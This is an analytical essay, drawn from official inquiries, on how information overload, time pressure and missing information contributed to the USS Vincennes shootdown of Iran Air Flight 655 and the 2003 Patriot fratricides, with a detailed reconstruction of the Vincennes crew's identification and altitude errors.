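# Information overload in the USS Vincennes shootdown and the 2003 Patriot fratricides

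## The two weapon systems and the four incidents

On 3 July 1988 the US Navy cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf. In March and April 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, and a US fighter fired on a Patriot battery. In all four incidents, the people who fired had working radars or warning receivers but misidentified their targets.

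The Vincennes carried Aegis, the US Navy combat system that links a ship's radar, computers, displays and missiles. The crew ran it from the combat information center, the room where sensor reports come together and officers direct engagements. Patriot is a US Army ground-based system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. Its firing unit, the battery, has one radar, one control station and a group of launchers. *Patriot*, a reference page from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, lists the usual number of launchers as six to eight. A battery needs about 90 soldiers, but only the control station is staffed during an engagement. Fratricide is a mistaken attack on one's own or allied forces, so the term applies to the 2003 incidents but not to the Vincennes shootdown.

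### The four incidents

Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus A300, took off from Bandar Abbas in southern Iran at 10:17 local time on 3 July 1988 on a scheduled flight to Dubai. Iran's military used the same airfield. The Vincennes was in a gun battle with Iranian small boats near the Strait of Hormuz. The ship's crew mistook the climbing airliner for an F-14 fighter, got no answer to their radio warnings, and fired two missiles, which struck it at 13,500 feet, about 8 nautical miles from the ship. All 290 people aboard died. The main record is the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). It contains the findings of Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, and comments from two senior officers who reviewed them: General George Crist of US Central Command and Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs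 of Staff.

The first Patriot shootdown happened on the night of 22 to 23 March 2003. A British Tornado, the second of a pair returning from a mission over Iraq, had begun its descent towards Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait when a Patriot missile hit it at just under 18,000 feet. The pilot and navigator died instantly. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the battery's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on a radar's emissions.

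On 25 March a Patriot battery locked its radar onto a US Air Force F-16 in Iraq. The pilot's equipment warned him, and he fired on the battery, mistaking it for an enemy missile site. Watts and Bode (2021), in *Automation and Autonomy in Air Defence Systems Catalogue (v.1)*, state, based on a press report, that he destroyed the battery. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense and reviewed Patriot's performance in the war, mentions only that the aircraft fired, and lists no deaths.

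On 2 April a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot. This time the aircraft was misclassified as a tactical ballistic missile, a short-range missile that follows an arcing, mostly unpowered path to its target. Iraq was firing such missiles, and the Army had sent Patriot to shoot them down.

### From radar contact to missile launch

In an air-defence engagement, the crew or its equipment detects an object, tracks it, identifies it, decides whether to engage it and, if so, fires. Each step relies on the result of the one before, so a crew that decides well on a wrong identification still fires at the wrong target.

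The two systems divided these steps differently between machine and operator.

| Step | Aegis on the Vincennes, 1988 | Patriot, 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Radar | Radar |
| Track | Computer | Computer |
| Identify | Operators, using IFF replies, flight path, airline schedules and radio warnings | Computer, which classifies the track; operators can review the result |
| Decide | Captain, advised by his officers, with his superior's agreement | Tactical control officer in semi-automatic mode; computer in automatic mode, unless an operator stops it |
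| Fire | Missile operator and captain, by button and key | Tactical control assistant in semi-automatic mode; computer in automatic mode |

The third row separates the 1988 case from those of 2003. Aegis accurately measured the aircraft's position, altitude and speed that day, but it did not determine what type of aircraft it was. In his endorsement of the US Department of Defense report, Admiral Crowe wrote that Aegis had never been advertised as capable of identifying aircraft type, and that this decision was "still a matter for human judgment". The radar operators could not tell a large contact from a small one, so an Airbus and a fighter looked alike until a person labelled them. On the Vincennes, an operator entered the label F-14. General Crist thought that this entry turned one sailor's announcement into a "positive, authoritative identification" for the rest of the team.

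The Patriot computer classified each track itself by comparing its speed, height, path and other characteristics with stored criteria, then put the matching symbol on the operators' screens. The crew could check the symbol against any other information they had. CSIS lists three people in the control station: a tactical control officer, who approves targets and confirms that the rules permit firing; a tactical control assistant, who launches; and a communications operator. On the Vincennes, the operator who misidentified the aircraft worked among more than a dozen others, several of whom had the correct data at their consoles.

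### Tracks and track numbers

A track is a radar contact that the computer follows over time and labels with a number. The number lets people in different rooms or on different ships refer to the same aircraft. The airliner's track number in most accounts is 4131.

An operator on the Vincennes could "hook" a track by selecting its symbol, and a small text display on the console would list the track's number, identity, position, course, speed, altitude, IFF replies, bearing and range. The captain and his senior officers also had four large screens, each 42 inches square, which showed the whole picture as symbols on a flat map. Operators could add a label of up to 24 characters to any symbol. The large screens could not show altitude in real time, so an officer who wanted to know whether an aircraft was climbing had to read its altitude from a console or ask someone who had.

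An aircraft's track number could change while it was being tracked. According to the US Department of Defense chronology, the Vincennes first reported the airliner to other ships as track 4474, and the number then changed to 4131. About five minutes after the first detection, one of her operators hooked 4474 and got a different aircraft, 110 miles away and flying at 11,900 feet. Fogarty concluded that no two aircraft had shared a number on the data link during the period that mattered. Even so, anyone who used track numbers to refer to aircraft had to know that the airliner's number had changed.

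### Identification friend or foe

In identification friend or foe (IFF), an interrogator on the ground, on a ship or in another aircraft sends a radio query, and a transponder on the queried aircraft replies with a code. Crews call this reply a squawk.

The replies come in modes, which can be used together or separately. Modes 1 and 2 are military. Mode 3 is the civilian mode, but military aircraft can use it too. Controllers assign each flight a four-digit Mode 3 code, and the tower at Bandar Abbas gave Flight 655 the code 6760. A related signal, Mode C, reports the aircraft's altitude. Mode 4 is military and encrypted, so it is the hardest for an enemy to imitate. In 2003 all coalition aircraft over Iraq also used the unencrypted Mode 1.

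Fogarty considered IFF codes "not absolute determinators" for an engagement, and Mode 3 the least reliable because every aircraft can send it. US forces had seen Iranian military aircraft answer in Modes 1, 2 and 3 and sometimes fly along commercial air routes. They had also seen airliners change modes and codes while crossing the Gulf. A Mode 3 reply could therefore come from an airliner or from a fighter whose pilot wanted to pass for one. A Mode 2 reply was stronger evidence of a military aircraft, provided it came from the aircraft in question. An operator on the Vincennes saw a Mode 2 reply with a code that US intelligence had linked to Iranian F-14s, and matched it to the wrong aircraft.

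A missing reply proves even less. An enemy pilot may have his transponder switched off, as the crews of Iranian F-4s apparently did when they threatened US ships on 18 April 1988. A friendly aircraft's transponder may have failed, perhaps without any warning to the crew, as the RAF inquiry concluded had happened on the Tornado. The interrogating side may also be at fault: the battery that shot down the Tornado had a working Mode 4 interrogator but had not loaded the Mode 1 codes, so it could check only Mode 4. Or the equipment may work badly. The Defense Science Board judged that Mode 4 "performed very poorly" in the 2003 war and added that training exercises had already shown this.

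The IFF test in *FM 44-46*, a US Army field manual for units with a different, short-range missile, never identifies an aircraft as an enemy. A correct Mode 4 reply means friend, a Mode 3 reply means possible friend, and a wrong reply or none means unknown. Patriot's classification criteria gave silence more weight, counting the lack of an IFF response as one of the characteristics of a hostile missile. This made some sense because missiles do not carry transponders, but it also meant that a friendly aircraft with a failed transponder had lost its best protection against misclassification.

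### Who may fire, and when

Rules of engagement are orders that define when a unit may fire. In the Gulf in 1988, they were based on self-defence. US commanders had received revised rules after an Iraqi aircraft attacked the frigate USS Stark in May 1987. Crowe said these meant that captains did not have to wait for an enemy to shoot first, and had an unambiguous duty to protect their ships once someone showed hostile intent. The captain of the Vincennes, Will Rogers, also asked for the agreement of his superior, who gave it but told him to warn the aircraft before firing.

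Patriot batteries had narrower orders in 2003. They were assigned to stop tactical ballistic missiles and had no assigned role against aircraft, but they could fire on anti-radiation missiles in self-defence. A crew would have had no reason or permission to fire on a Tornado that was correctly labelled on its screen, but it was permitted to fire once the label read anti-radiation missile.

Rules of engagement apply to what a crew believes it is facing, so investigators could find that both crews had obeyed them. Fogarty held that the Vincennes had acted within its rules given the information that reached the captain, and he recommended no change to them. The RAF inquiry also found that the Patriot crew had complied, but it criticised the rules as not robust enough to keep a friendly aircraft from being misclassified and then engaged. The British finding seems more useful on this point, because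 compliance does not show that a rule is good if crews can follow it exactly and still kill their own side.

A weapon's firing mode determines what happens if the crew does nothing, which is separate from what the rules of engagement allow the crew to do. In automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it, and in semi-automatic mode it fires only when an operator orders it to. Patriot could operate in either mode, and it had a separate setting for whether the computer or the operators carried out identification. General descriptions of Patriot can blur the difference between the two modes. CSIS calls Patriot engagements nearly autonomous, with only the final launch decision left to a person, which fits semi-automatic mode. Watts and Bode collect other descriptions in which the system runs by itself and the operator can override it, which fits automatic mode. They warn that public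 information on such functions is often vague and sometimes contradictory.

The Vincennes also carried automatic weapons, two close-in guns for last-ditch defence. One was out of order, and the other was in an automatic anti-air mode with "hold fire" switched on, so it could not fire on its own. Launching the missiles that hit Flight 655 required several human actions. An officer gave the order, an operator pressed the button that authorised firing, and the captain turned a key.

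Semi-automatic mode does not guarantee an independent judgement, though. In the Ministry of Defence account, the Patriot crew launched the missile that hit the Tornado, so people made the final decision, but they relied on a computer's classification and had about a minute to question it.

### Too much information, too little time, too little information

Discussions of these cases often put them all down to information overload. Three different conditions are at work, and they call for different remedies.

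Overload means that more information arrives than people can attend to and check, so they may miss facts that are available to them. In the Vincennes's combat information center, the team was handling a surface battle, a jammed gun, a helicopter that had come under fire, an Iranian patrol aircraft and the approaching airliner. US Department of Defense investigators found the internal voice circuits so busy that it was difficult to get information across. The airliner's true altitude was on a console directly in front of the captain's chief adviser on the air threat, but the adviser passed on a false one without looking. Better displays, fewer voices on a circuit or a clearer division of work might reduce this kind of overload.

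A crew is under time pressure when it must act before it can finish checking, even if it faces a single target in a quiet room with good data. Crowe put the airliner's approach at 5 to 6 miles a minute, so it covered ten miles in about two minutes. By Crist's count, seven minutes and five seconds passed between first detection and the decision to fire, and the captain had less than one minute to decide. Crowe blamed the short warning on geography rather than on Aegis, since the ship was close to Bandar Abbas and no display could have changed that.

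Missing information is the opposite of overload, because the crew lacks the fact that would settle the matter even when conditions are calm. The battery that shot down the Tornado is the clearer example. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, and it could contact its battalion headquarters only by a radio relay through a neighbouring battery. The RAF inquiry thought that a better view of the wider air picture would have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft. A data link might have supplied that view, but a faster computer or a tidier screen would not have.

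The conditions can occur together, and one can worsen another. Reports that a team could sort in ten minutes will overwhelm it if it has only three. The Vincennes crew also lacked facts that closer attention could not have supplied, such as a visual sighting of the aircraft or current information on the IFF codes that airlines were using. The Patriot crew had one minute to decide and also lacked information. It is still possible to ask which remedy would have prevented each error. A glance at a console would have shown the Vincennes crew that Flight 655 was climbing, but nothing on the Patriot crew's own screen showed that the approaching symbol was a Tornado.

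## How a climbing airliner was reported as a descending F-14

The crew of the Vincennes wrongly identified Flight 655 as an F-14 and, shortly before the captain fired, wrongly told him that it was losing altitude. The ship's computers held no F-14 transponder code for that track and no sign of a descent. The US Department of Defense investigators could explain the misidentification fairly well, because the ship's tapes recorded what one operator had done at his console. They never determined how the altitude error arose, and Admiral Crowe called it the "most puzzling mistake" of the day.

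### A reply from the wrong aircraft

Aegis collected IFF replies in two ways. Once a minute, it automatically interrogated the aircraft it was tracking in Modes 1, 2, 3 and C, and stored each reply with that aircraft's track. Flight 655 answered these queries only with Mode 3 code 6760 and its altitude. An operator could also interrogate an aircraft by hand and read the reply on a separate panel, the remote control indicator. This panel did not reliably tie a reply to a track, because it displayed whatever came back from the distance the operator had set with a marker called the range gate.

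The identification supervisor, who assigned identities to tracks, selected ("hooked") the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it hooked for almost 90 seconds. The symbol on his screen moved towards the ship with the aircraft, but he had to move the range gate by hand to keep interrogating the same aircraft. He did not, so his panel went on displaying replies from the area around the airfield. One was a Mode 2 reply, code 1100, that pointed to an Iranian F-14. At about 10:20 he announced the code and a possible F-14 to all stations on the ship's internal voice circuit.

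Flight 655 could not have sent the Mode 2 reply, because it carried a standard civilian transponder and Airbus had never delivered an aircraft with Mode 2. Fogarty concluded that the signal could have come from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, perhaps an F-14, an F-4 or a C-130 transport. At more than 40 miles, the curve of the earth would normally hide a parked aircraft from the ship. On some days, however, layers of air above a warm sea trap radio waves and carry them along the surface, an effect called ducting. A US military electronic warfare centre used weather readings that the Vincennes had taken that morning to calculate that one such layer reached up to about 485 feet and another to about 78 feet, and judged that IFF signals would have travelled well in both. The ship's radar data also showed unusually long detection ranges.

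The evidence for this account is good but incomplete. The tapes show how long the track stayed hooked, and the weather readings make ducting likely. But nobody identified the aircraft that replied, and General Crist said only that the source could not be verified and that ducting appeared plausible.

Fogarty's report mentions two other possible sources of confusion. A maintenance check after the shootdown found that one of the 16 phase shifters that steer the IFF antenna's beam had no output and another was slightly weak. The ship might therefore have picked up an occasional reply from a direction in which the antenna was not pointing, although the analysts did not think the fault significant. There was also an Iranian C-130 sending Mode 1 code 11, which an operator might misread as Mode 2 code 1100. The radar showed its take-off only as the missiles were leaving the ship, about four minutes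 after the F-14 announcement, so the plane could have caused the original error only if its transponder was already replying on the ground.

After the announcement, the tactical information coordinator, whose job included passing track information to the rest of the team, rightly interrogated the aircraft again and got only a Mode 3 reply. According to Fogarty, the coordinator remained convinced that it was an F-14. The missing Mode 2 reply did not disprove the identification, but it should have weakened it, because the only evidence that the aircraft was an F-14 rather than unknown was a Mode 2 code that had appeared once.

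### How the F-14 label spread

Several people in the combat information center thought they had already heard a warning about an F-14 from the signals exploitation space, where specialists analysed intercepted signals. The specialists denied sending one, and the tactical information coordinator remembered a "possible F-4" instead. Fogarty thought the specialists probably had raised the first F-14 alert, while Crist put more weight on the identification supervisor's report. Either way, people who believed they had heard the warning took the Mode 2 code as confirmation from a second source.

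The F-14 label then spread quickly. At about 10:20 the tactical information coordinator reported the track as "Astro", the code word for an F-14, on a radio net that other ships could hear. An operator added an F-14 tag to its symbol on the large screens. The captain's chief adviser on the air threat told the task force commander, a rear admiral aboard a flagship in Bahrain, that an Iranian F-14 was approaching at 32 miles. The flagship had no working data link, so the admiral's staff could not compare this report with the radar picture. The aircraft carrier USS Forrestal radioed that it held the track too, but this was probably not independent confirmation. Its radar plane never detected the airliner and showed it only because other ships had reported it over the data link.

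The recorded radio warnings show the crew growing more certain that the aircraft was a fighter. On the military distress frequency, they first addressed an "unidentified Iranian aircraft". About two minutes later they called it an "Iranian fighter", and when the airliner was 20 miles away they called it an "Iranian F-14". On the civilian distress frequency, they continued to call it unidentified or unknown. Fogarty thought the airliner's pilot was probably too busy with the climb and air traffic control to monitor that frequency.

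At about 10:21 an officer who had watched the track climb slowly through 8,000 or 9,000 feet said "possible COMAIR", meaning commercial aircraft, to the captain and his air adviser. Captain Rogers acknowledged him, but nobody else in the room took up the suggestion. It was unsupported, spoken only once, and not shown on any display. The F-14 report came with a code that matched an intelligence warning, and by then it was on the large screens and several radio nets.

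Crowe defended the crew by pointing out that the sensors had provided no clear evidence that the aircraft was not an F-14. This was true, but it set a test that an airliner could hardly pass. The air adviser even counted it in favour of the label that the signals specialists had sent nothing to contradict it. Other data could not separate the two types:

- **Radar emissions.** The ship detected none from the aircraft. An F-14 can fly with its radar off, and the ship's receiver had little chance of detecting an Airbus's weather radar, which has a narrow beam and was pointing upwards during the climb.
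- **Speed.** Iranian F-14s patrolled at 350 to 400 knots, and an Airbus normally climbs at 350 to 370 knots. Flight 655 was flying at about 380.

The frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles from the Vincennes, was tracking the same aircraft. Two of her crew said they had judged it to be a "Haj" flight, the ships' nickname for Flight 655, and one said he had told the officer in charge of the ship's weapons, who did not remember hearing it. The captain of the Sides noted an altitude of 11,000 feet, decided that the aircraft was no threat to his ship and turned his attention to an Iranian patrol plane. These accounts were given after the aircraft was known to be an airliner, so hindsight may have influenced them. But in a recorded warning broadcast at about 10:23, the Sides's operator addressed the aircraft by its Mode 3 code rather than as an F-14.

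### The airline schedule and the 150 challenges

When the track first appeared, the identification supervisor checked the airline schedule at his console for a civilian flight that might explain it. Flight 655 was due to leave Bandar Abbas at 09:50 but took off 27 minutes late, at 10:17. (A table in the same report lists its departure as 09:59, but Fogarty's findings and Crowe's endorsement both use 09:50.) The next civilian departure was listed for 12:40, so no scheduled departure matched the time of the takeoff.

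The schedule could have helped only a reader who allowed for delays. Airliners often leave late, so a gap of 27 minutes is weak evidence that a flight is not the one on the list. The crew had few ways to check whether the aircraft was a late airliner. The task force had first sent airline schedules to its ships on 28 June, five days before the shootdown. It had no official list of the IFF codes that airlines used, only notes passed from ship to ship, so nobody on the Vincennes could look up 6760. Calling air traffic control was also difficult. Each ship kept its only VHF radio on the civilian distress frequency, and changing the radio's preset channels could take an hour or more.

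The task force's own experience pointed towards a military aircraft. Its staff counted the radio challenges that US ships in the area had issued between 2 June and 2 July 1988:

| Aircraft challenged | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian military | 125 | 83% |
| Commercial | 2 | 1.3% |
| Other | 23 | 15% |
| Total | 150 | 100% |

A sailor who had taken part in these challenges would have learned that the aircraft ships challenged were nearly always military. But the figures cover only those aircraft, not all traffic over the Gulf. At least 1,775 airline flights passed through the airspace controlled from Oman in a single week that July. Most airliners flew high and did not come from Iran, so crews could identify them easily and had no reason to challenge them. Flight 655 was low, had just left an Iranian airfield and was heading for a US ship, so it was one of the few airliners that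 looked like the aircraft ships usually challenged.

The challenge figures do not show how often an aircraft climbing out of Bandar Abbas in mid-morning was an airliner, which is what mattered for the Vincennes. The airfield had ten civilian flights scheduled for 3 July. Iranian F-14s had flown one patrol from it on each of the previous eight days. On both 1 and 2 July the patrol began at 10:30 local time, and Flight 655's delay brought its departure to within 13 minutes of that time. Fogarty's report lists these patrol times but draws no conclusion from them, and it does not establish whether the identification supervisor knew them.

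US ships had challenged seven F-14s in the second half of the month and none in the first, because the fighters had moved to Bandar Abbas only on 25 June. The crew therefore had recent reasons to expect an F-14, and also a reason to interpret silence as hostile. But the briefing for arriving ships had warned them that neither Iranian nor commercial aircraft would answer on the military frequency, so only the civilian frequency offered any chance of a reply from an airliner.

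### Recorded and remembered altitudes

The altitude error is harder to explain because the correct altitude was on the consoles. Radar data put the airliner at 900 feet when the ship first detected it, 7,000 feet at 29 nautical miles, 9,200 at 22, 11,230 at 16 and 12,370 at 12. It was still climbing when the missiles hit. The aircraft's own altitude signal also rose throughout, reaching 12,900 feet three seconds before impact, and witnesses on the USS Sides remembered a climb.

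The crew's memories were different. The table sets some of them beside the recorded altitude at the same distance from the ship.

| Operator on the Vincennes | Distance (nautical miles) | Altitude he remembered (feet) | Altitude recorded (feet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air tracker who broadcast the military-frequency warnings | 25 | 12,000 | 8,400 |
| Combat systems coordinator | 22 | 10,300 | 9,200 |
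| Tactical information coordinator | 15 | 11,000 | 11,400 |
| Air controller | 15 | 7,700 | 11,000 |
| Tactical information coordinator | 10 | 10,000 | 12,950 |
| Air tracker | 10 | 7,800 | 12,950 |

The air tracker said he had not "been able to get [the 7,800 feet] out of my mind". The combat systems coordinator never saw a descent. About nine and a half hours after the shootdown, the Vincennes reported in an official message that the aircraft had been at 7,800 feet and descending, with a speed of 445 knots. The recorded speed was about 385 knots.

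Recorded radio traffic is better evidence of what the operators read at the time. In successive warnings, they gave the aircraft's altitude as 4,000, 7,000, 9,000 and 10,000 feet, and each figure agreed with the system data. The last warning came when the airliner was 20 miles away. Yet the air tracker, who made the military-frequency broadcasts himself, testified that the aircraft had begun to descend between 25 and 20 miles. His memory is therefore unreliable about when he saw a descent begin, and perhaps about whether he saw one at all.

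Fogarty found that the range and altitude reports reaching the captain were correct until the airliner was about 15 miles away, at about 10:23:45. Reports of a descent followed, mainly from the tactical information coordinator. Three other operators supported him, but Crowe doubted whether they had reached the same conclusion independently. There is no recording of these reports, which went over an internal voice circuit that is not on the investigators' list of recorded circuits. Too many people, including the captain, remembered the reports for them to be a later invention. The evidence for their exact timing and wording is testimony that investigators began collecting three days later.

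### Scenario fulfilment

The mismatch between the tapes and the testimony led Fogarty to ask for a Navy medical team, a psychiatrist and a physiologist, who arrived after the formal hearings had ended. They explained the mismatch as scenario fulfilment, the unconscious bending of new information to fit a situation one already believes in. On this account, the Mode 2 report convinced the identification supervisor and the tactical information coordinator that they were facing an F-14. The aircraft was heading for the ship and ignoring warnings, which fitted an attack. An attacking fighter would be expected to dive, so the tactical information coordinator came to perceive and report a dive.

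The team also considered his position in the group. He thought the officer coordinating the ship's anti-air defence was inexperienced and weak, and he took on a leading role himself. He testified that he used every gap on the voice circuit to remind the senior officers of the aircraft during the gun battle, and by the end he was shouting. His listeners heard no competing account and accepted his.

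Scenario fulfilment explains why the coordinator's error fit an attack. Crist accepted this explanation, reasoning that the coordinator could not have been reading from his console, where the altitude was rising. Scenario fulfilment explains the timing of the error less well. The coordinator had been sure the aircraft was an F-14 since about 10:20, yet more than three minutes later he still remembered a correct altitude of 11,000 feet. If belief alone had distorted his reading, the distortion should have started earlier. Growing tension as the aircraft came within missile range may account for the delay, but the medical team could not test this, and Fogarty wrote only that stress and distortion "may have played a major role".

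### Range heard as altitude

Fogarty offered a simpler possibility for the reports made after the aircraft came within 15 miles. The coordinator may have called out only the aircraft's distance, which his listeners took for its altitude, or swapped the two numbers when he read his console. The distance was falling while the altitude rose.

The reports support the idea that listeners mistook ranges for altitudes more than Fogarty's brief mention suggests. Crist described the reported descent as 1,000 feet per mile. If someone calls "eleven, ten, nine" as an aircraft closes from 11 miles to 9, listeners who take the numbers as thousands of feet will hear exactly that rate. The coordinator remembered the aircraft at 10,000 feet when it was 10 miles away. The circuit was crowded and the team did not always follow standard phrasing, so a bare number would have been easy to misunderstand.

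This explanation cannot account for every memory. The air controller and the air tracker gave altitudes between 7,700 and 7,800 feet at distances of 10 and 15 miles, and swapping range and altitude does not produce those figures. The coordinator also testified that he had reported an altitude, not just a range, though he would have said the same if he had mixed up the numbers without noticing.

### Memory of the fall

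Some of the low altitude figures probably date from after the missiles hit the airliner. The tapes show it at 10,500 feet 21 seconds after impact, 8,300 feet ten seconds later and 1,900 feet 40 seconds after that. An operator who kept watching his console would have seen a real, rapid descent.

Fogarty applied this explanation to the supervisor of the air controllers, who remembered 7,800 feet at a distance of 6 miles. The missiles struck at 8 miles, so a reading at 6 miles must have come after impact, and the recorded altitude reached 7,800 feet about 33 seconds after impact. Two other operators remembered about 7,000 feet at 6 miles, which fits the same moment. The air tracker's 7,800 feet may also have come from after impact, and he may have connected it with the wrong distance.

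People may then have picked up the 7,800-foot figure from one another. Several members of the crew remembered the airliner's Mode 3 code as 6675, although it sent only 6760 from take-off to impact, and the ship's message that evening included both the wrong code and the 7,800 feet. Their shared mistake about the code suggests a shared source, so several people remembering 7,800 feet is not strong evidence of what any of them saw. Memories of the airliner's fall after it was hit could explain why witnesses were later so sure of the low altitudes, but not why anyone told the captain about a descent before he fired.

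### The track-number hypothesis

Rogers argued that his crew had read data from another aircraft. The airliner was first track 4474, then became 4131 after the Sides reported it under that number on Link 11, the radio data link ships use to share their tracks. At about 10:21 the British destroyer HMS Manchester joined the link and reported a friendly strike aircraft over the Gulf of Oman, more than 100 miles to the south-east, as track 4474. Anyone on the Vincennes who entered the old number during the next minute or two would have got the second aircraft's data.

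Dotterway's 1992 master's thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, supported Rogers. She used graphs, correlation and regression to compare the system's data on speed, altitude, range and time with the figures that witnesses remembered. She concluded that there had been a track-number problem and that the crew had failed to distinguish between two aircraft, mainly because nothing in their procedures corrected the mistake. In her view, stress mattered less than the official diagnosis suggested.

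Some evidence in Fogarty's timeline supports her. When an operator hooked 4474 at about 10:22, the aircraft that came up was a distant one flying at 11,900 feet and 448 knots. That speed is close to the 445 knots in the ship's message and far from the airliner's recorded speed. The air tracker remembered the airliner being at 12,000 feet in that same minute, when it was actually at 8,400. He also used the number 4474 when he testified about the aircraft's transponder replies.

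Fogarty's finding that no Link 11 track crossover occurred does not rule this out, because it covers only track number 4131. In his timeline, 4474 belonged first to the airliner and later to the strike aircraft. An operator could have looked up the wrong aircraft by using an outdated number, even with no fault in the link.

The timing is a more serious objection. The system dropped track 4474 forty seconds after the operator selected it, so it was gone by 10:23:40 at the latest. The wrong altitude reports reached the captain from about 10:23:45. In the timeline, only one operator selected 4474, for five seconds, and a single reading of 11,900 feet does not show a descent. Investigators could not recover what was selected on the consoles of the captain, his air adviser and the tactical action officer, who directed the surface battle, so one of them might have selected the wrong track unnoticed.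 But the adviser testified that he had relied on other people's reports, and the captain was using his console to follow the small boats.

Dotterway's statistics cannot fill this gap. She used the public version of Fogarty's report, which omitted classified passages, and interviewed Rogers, who had a strong interest in the answer. If remembered figures resemble another aircraft's data, someone may have read the wrong track, but the resemblance cannot show who did so or when. The old track number may well explain the wrong speed and one or two early altitude readings. For the reports that reached the captain in the last half minute, the recorded times fit better with a team that already expected an attack and confused range with altitude.

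### What the displays contributed

Fogarty considered altitude one of the most useful signs that an unknown aircraft had no hostile intent. The large screens showed the F-14 tag but could not show altitude in real time. An officer watching them therefore always saw the mistaken identification, but had to look elsewhere for the evidence against it.

The text readout on a console listed range and altitude together as plain numbers, among about ten other items, so an operator could confuse them. It showed the current altitude but not whether the aircraft was climbing or descending. To find out, an operator had to read the figure, remember it and read it again some seconds later. Some consoles had no altitude readout. One radar operator said he had heard that the target had dropped by thousands of feet, and that his own console did not show altitude.

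The tag labeled the track an F-14 without showing that the label rested on one momentary reply, or that the automatic interrogations had never received Mode 2 from that aircraft. Aegis did not warn the crew that the hand-operated IFF panel and the system's own data disagreed.

The large screen in front of the air adviser also misrepresented the airway from Bandar Abbas, showing a corridor 20 miles wide as a single line slightly west of its true centre. Rogers believed that airliners kept close to the centre line, so he counted Flight 655's being 3 or 4 miles off it as a reason for suspicion. A band 20 miles wide on the screen would have shown the aircraft well inside its corridor.

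The IFF panel helped cause the misidentification, because hooking an aircraft appeared to select it for interrogation even though the range gate was still pointed elsewhere. The lack of altitude on the large screens probably did not cause the false reports of a descent, but it made them harder to catch, because a senior officer had to turn to a console to check them.

Crowe and the defence secretary, Frank Carlucci, visited a mock-up of the Aegis displays during the review. Crowe wrote afterwards that a captain needed some way to separate crucial information from the rest without shifting his attention between displays. Fogarty recommended that the Navy find a way to make the range gate follow the hooked track, and that it reconsider the large screens so they could show altitude.

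## Whether overload explains the decision to fire on Flight 655

In the last half minute before he fired, Captain Rogers was told that an F-14 was diving towards his ship. The report was false, and the gun battle, the noise and the crowded voice circuits help explain why nobody corrected it. But these conditions explain the decision to fire only if a correct report would have changed his mind, and the senior officers who reviewed the case disagreed about that. Critics later argued that the main causes came earlier, when Rogers took the ship north to fight small boats.

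### The official verdicts

In his report, signed on 28 July 1988, Fogarty concluded that Rogers had acted prudently, given the information he used, the short time he had and his belief that his own ship and the frigate USS Elmer Montgomery were in danger. He found no negligent or culpable conduct by anyone in the US Navy, and recommended no disciplinary or administrative action. He also rejected the charge, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* (1988), that the ship had deliberately shot down the airliner.

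Crist endorsed the report on 5 August. He agreed that Rogers had made the correct decision on the facts available to him, but he blamed the captain's air adviser, whom newspapers named as Lieutenant Commander Scott Lustig. Rogers had chosen Lustig as his best air-defence officer and relied on him while following the small boats. Crist wrote that Lustig told the captain "as a fact" that the aircraft had left its flight path to attack and was descending rapidly. Lustig had heard this from one or two petty officers and had not checked it. Crist thought this last report "may have been pivotal". He issued Lustig a non-punitive letter of censure, a private reprimand that stays out of an officer's record.

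Crowe reviewed both documents on 18 August and doubted that the altitude report had been decisive. He reasoned that an aircraft 9 miles away at 13,000 feet could still have attacked in the remaining distance. He also did not think the F-14 label was critical, because without it the aircraft would have stayed "unidentified assumed hostile" and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. Crowe recommended dropping the censure because Lustig was not culpable, and because a letter meant to be private could not stay private after so much publicity.

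Carlucci withdrew the letter the next day. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew* (1988), he told reporters that none of the crew's errors was crucial singly and that together they did not decisively change the picture. The newspaper attributed the censure to Fogarty's panel, but Crist had issued it, against Fogarty's recommendation. A commentator in Stars and Stripes (1988) took the outcome as an assurance to naval officers in the Gulf that Washington would not second-guess them. Rogers kept his command. According to Ghasemi's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655* (2004), he and Lustig later received the Legion of Merit, with citations that did not mention the airliner.

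If Crowe is right that the errors made no difference, the crew is cleared, but overload explains little about the decision to fire, because a calm team with accurate information would have fired too. Overload matters much more if Crist is right that a false report tipped the decision.

The order of events favours Crist, though not conclusively. With the aircraft 28 miles away, Rogers told his superior that he intended to fire at 20 miles unless it turned back. The altitude reports were still correct then, so he was not reacting to a reported descent. But when the aircraft reached 20 miles and Lustig asked to engage, Rogers held off because the ship had detected no radar signals from it. The ship still had not detected any when he fired, but by then the aircraft was much closer, and he had been hearing for 20 to 30 seconds that it was losing altitude. Rogers testified that the altitude was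 only one piece of information among many. Nobody can now separate the effect of the altitude reports from that of the shrinking distance.

The task force commander had earlier agreed to the engagement because the crew of the Vincennes had told him that the aircraft was an F-14 heading for the ship. Crowe did not consider whether the commander would have agreed as readily to firing on an unidentified aircraft.

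### The captain's reasons

Rogers gave the investigators a list of factors that led him to declare the aircraft hostile. The public version of the U.S. Department of Defense report includes 15 of them. These fall into three groups when compared with the recorded data.

| Type of reason | What Rogers listed |
|---|---|
| General warnings and intelligence | F-14s had moved to Bandar Abbas; Iranian fighters had flown during the sea battle of 18 April; commanders expected attacks over the 4 July weekend; they also expected retaliation for a recent Iraqi victory; F-14s could carry weapons for use against ships |
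| Accurate or nearly accurate observations | The aircraft did not answer warnings; it was off the centre line of the airway; it was lower than airliners the crew had seen; it was gaining speed; it was heading for the ship; it sent out no radar signals; nobody could identify it by sight |
| False reports or impressions | It was losing altitude; it was sending an F-14's Mode 2 code; it was manoeuvring into an attack position |

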